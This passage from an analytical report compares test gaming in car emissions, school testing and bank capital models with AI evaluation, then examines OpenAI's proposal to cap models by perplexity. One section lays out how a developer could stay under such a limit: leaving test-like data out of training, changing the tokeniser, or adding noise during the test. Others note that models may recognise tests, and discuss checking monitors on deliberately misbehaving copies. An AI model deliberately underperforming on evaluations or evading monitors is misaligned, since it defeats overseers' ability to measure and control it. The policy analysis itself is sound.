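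| Reported chance of default | Actual defaults compared with reported | Capital per €100 at the reported risk | Capital per €100 at the actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | Almost 10 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.12–0.39% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.39–1.14% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.14% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

If the banks had used actual default rates instead of the estimates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

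Supervisors had approved every model, and a bank had to use a model internally for at least three years before it could apply for approval. But supervisors checked hundreds of models one at a time, which made a pattern across banks hard to see. They also didn't see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues calculated that banks charged an average of 8.8% on loans under the new approach and 7.9% on the others, although the banks had reported the loans under the new approach as safer.

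Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of outright fraud. They found no sign that banks lowered their risk estimates for existing borrowers when the new approach took effect. The underestimates were worse for loans made after the reform. One innocent explanation is that a bank tends to win business from companies its model overrates, because it offers them better terms than competitors do. The interest rates suggest the banks knew of the higher risk, but either way they had less capital than the rule was meant to require.

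### The limits on banks' models

Regulators let banks keep using their own models but limited how far the models could lower capital requirements. A&O Shearman's *Basel III finally finalized* describes this limit, the "output floor", as a backstop. Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed* reports that regulators agreed on a floor of 72.5% in December 2017. A bank's risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. If the standard approach requires €8 of capital and the bank's models give €4, the bank now needs €5.80.

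The reform also set a minimum for the default estimates themselves, which was 0.05% for loans to companies, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Basel Committee finalises the Basel III agreements*. This would have done little to correct the errors in the German data. Among the loans that banks rated safest, the average estimate was 0.06%, already above the minimum, while the actual default rate was 0.53%.

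The output floor is more useful, but it applies to a bank's total. A bank can still underestimate the risk of some loans if high requirements on others keep the total above the floor. Supervisors also can't use the floor to identify which models are wrong. But it works even if nobody detects the error, which matters because outside researchers needed several years and access to a national register to do so.

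The reform's effect on the accuracy of banks' estimates is uncertain, partly because countries have been slow to adopt it. In November 2025 the committee behind the rules was still reaffirming its commitment to "full and consistent implementation", according to A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee publishes summary of meeting discussion and forward-looking priorities* (2025). Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* finds material differences between countries' versions of the rules.

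### The value of a second measure

In all of these cases, the gap became clear when someone compared the official result with a measure that the tested party had not prepared for. Some comparisons needed more data than others. Three cars were enough to raise suspicions about Volkswagen, because its emissions on the road were so far above the limit. ICCT needed records from many drivers, because fuel use varies between drivers and the gap was an average.

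The second measure, NAEP, worked partly because little depended on it. If Kentucky had paid schools for their NAEP results, teachers would have had the same reason to prepare for NAEP as for KIRIS. A regulator of AI models could therefore use a second test to decide where to investigate, without setting a pass mark for it. The regulator might give each model a small set of new tasks and investigate any model whose results differ greatly from its official score.

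### Independent testers also missed the gaps

Self-testing may partly explain the gaps. Carmakers ran the programme that failed to catch Volkswagen, Chicago's teachers could change the answers used to judge them, and banks designed their own models. Kentucky fits this explanation less well because the state ran the test and the schools took it, though state officials also had an interest in announcing gains.

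The American environmental agency and the German bank supervisors were independent of the firms, but they missed the gaps too. The agency repeated the laboratory test that Volkswagen's software could recognise. The supervisors examined each model separately, but the pattern was visible only across many loans and banks. Behn and colleagues doubt that models supplied by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would still have had a reason to change their behaviour in response.

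The right check depends on what went wrong. In Chicago, repeating the test under supervision was enough because the cheating happened after pupils had written their answers. In Kentucky, repeating KIRIS would probably have produced the same inflated scores. An AI auditor who only reruns a developer's benchmark could miss the same kind of inflation.

### Narrow tests and flexible rules

Europe's old driving cycle and the American laboratory test support the view that a narrow, fixed test is the easiest to satisfy without achieving its aim. Kentucky's school test supports it only in part. That test had written answers and a broad range of tasks, but scores still became inflated because teachers could predict enough of it. Making an AI benchmark longer or more realistic will therefore not protect it if developers can predict the next version.

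The banks' rule, by contrast, was broad and flexible. Each bank could design models to suit its own customers, and this freedom let banks report less risk. Banks that could estimate more of the inputs themselves tended to have lower capital requirements but higher losses, although this comparison was too imprecise to be conclusive. Behn and colleagues suggest that simpler rules with less discretion might work better.

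AI regulators face both dangers, whether they fix one public benchmark or let developers choose the tests, as current laws largely do. Banking's output floor offers a partial answer. It lets a firm use its own method but limits how far the result can depart from that of a common method. Similarly, an AI developer could use its own tests to argue that a model is less dangerous than the common test suggests, but only up to a fixed limit.

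### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Fuel use and loan defaults can be measured, so tests that predict them can be checked against what happens. The German study included nearly 238,000 yearly observations of loans under the banks' models, with about 6,200 defaults, so the error in the estimates was plain. The worst harms that AI tests are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened. Suppose one model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe and another has a 0.1% chance. The first has about a 90% chance of going ten years without contributing to one, and the second has about a 99% chance. A decade without a catastrophe would hardly help a regulator to tell them apart.

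Regulators can still check some intermediate steps, such as beginners' success in a laboratory or unauthorised actions by deployed AI agents. These happen more often than catastrophes, but each is only one step towards the harm. Unlike a bank supervisor, who can eventually learn the true default rate, an AI regulator may never learn the true chance of a catastrophe.

AI also changes faster than these industries did. Volkswagen sold the affected cars for about seven years before regulators acted, and ten years passed between Germany's introduction of Basel II and the agreement on the output floor. The best AI score on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months. If a regulator waited years for evidence of a gap, the evidence would be about models that few people still used, and the developer might have changed its training methods several times since.

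AI testers have one advantage, which is that an exact copy of a model stays the same, while pupils grow up and cars wear out. If a law required developers to keep every model they had tested, along with the software around it, a regulator could give an old model a new test years later and find out whether the original score had been misleading, without waiting for the harm.

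## OpenAI's proposal to base shared limits on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Most AI benchmarks instead score a model on tasks. He also wants developers to agree on perplexity limits that none of them would cross until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

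### The limit and the milestone

The only example Pachocki gives of sufficient progress is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). He expects current auditing methods to work less well as models improve, partly because models will recognise tests more often. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that he wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and the conditions for exceeding it, and eventually a series of such limits.

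OpenAI's chief scientist gave no figure for the first limit and no starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal includes no method for measuring the milestone and doesn't identify who would verify it.

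OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had raised the similar idea of capping how much frontier capability could grow each year, with an international authority to inspect developers. In September 2026, Pachocki said he hoped for voluntary slowdowns until "shared safety bars are established", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. The November proposal offers a way to measure the limit but doesn't include an authority to inspect developers.

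OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, signed a statement on keeping people in control of AI, which InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) covered on 1 December. In it, OpenAI proposes evolving limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities, and says developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The company calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. It says the conditions for the first threshold should concern how well people can monitor the model.

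OpenAI argues that the standards should be common because a company that is cautious alone puts itself at a disadvantage. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether its competitors had comparable standards. InfoCom notes that the statement leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

### How to calculate log-perplexity

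A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average of these values over all N tokens:

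log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model predicts the correct token with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is about 0.77. A lower average means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to this average, or about 2.2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

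The same number measures how far the model could compress the text, because a compression program can use short codes for the tokens the model expects. Pachocki therefore describes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as training a compressor. In his view, most later techniques only harness the intelligence it produces, so progress in compression is the best guide to where AI is heading.

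### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for its models from GPT-3.5 onwards and linked some of these figures to new abilities. In the table, "typical probability" is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
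| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model that solved open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing questions |
| Expected next window | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year, according to Free Press Journal. After the company moved to a model at about 0.76, solutions arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

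Hindustan Times reports that the figures come from a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI had already preferred such data when it developed GPT-4.5, to avoid contamination. But a private codebase is a narrow sample of human writing, and Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

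The link between each level and each ability is also weaker than it appears in the table. OpenAI matched them afterwards, using one company's models, and almost everything else about those models improved over the same period. Pachocki acknowledges that it would have been hard to predict which ability would appear at which level. A regulator could therefore use the figures as a reason to look for new abilities near 0.70, but not as evidence that 0.71 is safe.

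### Doubts about the shape of the curve

OpenAI's perplexity curve is nearly flat for almost three years and then falls steeply. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, as do GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. Steady improvement begins with GPT-5.3. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automated research.

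Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. But the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

One possible cause is a change of tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the curve may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser divided the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's total loss would be spread over fewer tokens, and its score would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. A later model that scored 0.91 with the new tokeniser would then be better than GPT-4, but without a correction the curve would show them as equal, and this would account for part of the flat stretch.

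The amount of text matters too, and according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the tokens are independent, a text of 10,000 tokens gives a 95% margin of about 0.03 either way, which is wider than the window from 0.68 to 0.70. A million tokens would reduce the margin to about 0.003. Real margins would be larger because neighbouring tokens are related. Comparisons between models on the same text are usually more precise, however.

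### Converting tokens to bytes

Differences between tokenisers also make it misleading to compare perplexity scores from different developers. Suppose two models process the same 1,000 bytes of text (bytes are the units in which computers store text). Model A's tokeniser produces 250 tokens and model B's produces 200. Multiplying each model's log-perplexity by its number of tokens gives its total loss, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

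| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Total loss | 200 nats | 190 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.274 |

B looks worse per token, but it predicts the whole text better. Its tokens are longer, so each one is harder to guess, but it has fewer of them to guess. Bits per byte shows this correctly because both models have to predict the same number of bytes:

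bits per byte = total loss in nats / (0.693 × number of bytes)

Outsiders can't convert OpenAI's figures using only the log-perplexity. They would also need the number of tokens and bytes in the private code, or at least the ratio between them for each tokeniser.

The conversion makes the units the same, but it doesn't remove the effect of different training data. If B trained on much more code than A, it might predict code better and medical papers worse. OpenAI's own code would be a particularly poor test for a competitor if OpenAI's models had learned the company's programming style from related files. The conversion also doesn't account for how much preceding text each model can see, or give anyone access to a private test set.

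### The case for a perplexity limit

Perplexity doesn't saturate the way a task benchmark does, because a model can keep improving its predictions until only the true randomness of the text remains. Hindustan Times reports that Pachocki thinks models had largely saturated the benchmarks of the time by the time GPT-4 arrived.

The measure will still become harder to interpret near that floor. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki conceding that nobody knows where the floor is, and that small gains near it will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove 20% of the avoidable loss, and a fall from 0.70 to 0.66 would remove 40%. If it were 0.40, the same two falls would remove 10% and 13%. Evenly spaced limits on this scale could therefore allow much larger gains in intelligence later on.

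Another advantage is that a developer can measure perplexity during pretraining, long before it has a product to test, and could stop the run before the model crosses a limit. Many legal duties, by contrast, apply at release.

Perplexity may also be a better trigger than computing power, which European and American laws now use, because it would reflect gains from more efficient training methods. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this argument in a personal reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, but doubted that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing AI development.

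### What perplexity leaves out

Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. On OpenAI's own curve, for example, GPT-5.2 had a similar perplexity to GPT-4, though it was far more capable. Changing the harness also greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, while the perplexity of its base model stayed the same.

A perplexity limit could therefore push progress into the stages it doesn't measure. A company could stop pretraining just short of the limit and use its remaining computing power to teach the model to reason and use tools. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal could close this gap, but OpenAI's later statement doesn't name them. A limit on dangerous abilities would have to rely heavily on those measurements.

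Perplexity is also an average, so it is a poor measure of any particular danger. Suppose a test text has a million tokens, and 100 of them describe a crucial step in making a pathogen. If the model's average loss on those 100 tokens falls from 3 to 1, its average loss over the whole text falls by only 0.0002. Two models could have nearly the same perplexity even if only one developer had removed hazardous biology from the training data. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. He wants to track it because he thinks further progress is likely to bring new abilities, including some that nobody has thought to test.

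Finally, the published scores come from OpenAI's internal code, and InfoCom, relaying TechCrunch, reports that third parties can't verify them. Publishing the code would let them check the scores, but it would also expose company secrets and let future models train on the test.

### How a company could stay above the limit

A developer trying to avoid a perplexity limit would want its model to predict the test text badly. Training on the test would lower the model's perplexity and bring it closer to the limit, so the developer would have no reason to do that. It could instead leave similar text out of the training data. If the test were all code, for example, a model trained on less code could remain above the limit while improving at biology.

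Changing the tokeniser would be easier still. Suppose the limit is 0.70 nats per token, and a model falls below it by scoring 0.68 on a text of 250 tokens, for a total loss of 170 nats. If a different tokeniser divided the text into 240 tokens, a model that predicted the text equally well would score about 0.71 and stay within the rule. A limit in bits per byte would prevent this.

A company could also make the model's predictions worse during the test, for example by adding noise to the probabilities. Such cheating takes no skill, because making a good model look bad is much easier than the reverse. The rule would also have to specify at what stage of training to measure the model, since training it to follow instructions can make it worse at predicting ordinary text.

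### Responses to the proposal

Altman called Pachocki's post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile" and linked it to the promise in the White House Accord to establish common standards. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on, and hoped other companies would publish their figures. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic had. In these comments, all of which appear in Mowshowitz's article, OpenAI gets more credit for its openness than for the details of a limit.

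Support from competitors is harder to find. The Vanguard USA notes that neither Pachocki's post nor TechCrunch's report on it describes another developer agreeing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations but has not named a specific alternative measure. He wants Anthropic and Google to publish their scores even if nobody can compare them yet, because changes within one family of models would still be informative. He also quotes Nathan Calvin, who suspects that an unredacted METR report already contains Anthropic's equivalent figures but says he has no inside information.

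PYMNTS reports two objections. Google DeepMind researchers say that low perplexity doesn't prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief says that scores from different laboratories aren't directly comparable. These may be general remarks about perplexity rather than replies to Pachocki. The first is a good reason to use perplexity only with other tests, and Pachocki has conceded the second.

### What a shared version would need

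OpenAI has proposed a measure and published its own results, but a common regime would also need a shared text, a fixed procedure and someone to check the scores.

| Part of a regime | What OpenAI has offered | What a shared version would need |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Scores on its own private code | A common held-out text covering several subjects |
| Procedure | A standard formula | Bits per byte, a fixed amount of preceding text and an agreed stage of training |
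| Report | A series of scores for its models | The same fields from every developer, with results by subject and margins of error |
| Checking | None by outsiders | An independent body that runs or supervises the test |

A neutral body could keep the common text. The text should include code, scientific writing and ordinary prose in several languages, with a separate score for each, so that a developer couldn't stay above the limit by neglecting one subject. NIST's AITE programme already does this kind of work for other tests.

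Such a text would be much cheaper to replace than a set of expert questions. The testing body would need only writing that the models haven't seen, such as unpublished documents, with no answer key or grader. But some texts are harder to predict than others, so it would have to adjust the limit for each new text, as it would for a new version of a benchmark.

To check a model's perplexity, a testing body would need access to the base model, which companies often don't release, and to the probability of every token, which most of them don't provide to customers. Before seeing the text, the developer could give the testing body a digital fingerprint of the model. An inspector could then watch the test on the developer's own computers and confirm that the fingerprint matches, so the developer would never have to hand over the model. The body could discard the text afterwards. The inspector would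 also need training records to confirm that the company had submitted its strongest base model.

The limit is supposed to hold until monitoring improves, so the regime would need a separate test for that milestone. One option is to train copies of a model to misbehave in known ways and count how many cases the new monitor catches. If it caught all of 299 independent cases, evaluators could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 1% of cases of that kind. A model's own misbehaviour might look different from the behaviour evaluators had trained into the copies, so someone would still have to judge whether the result was good enough. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will require some judgement, but it has not said who would make those decisions.
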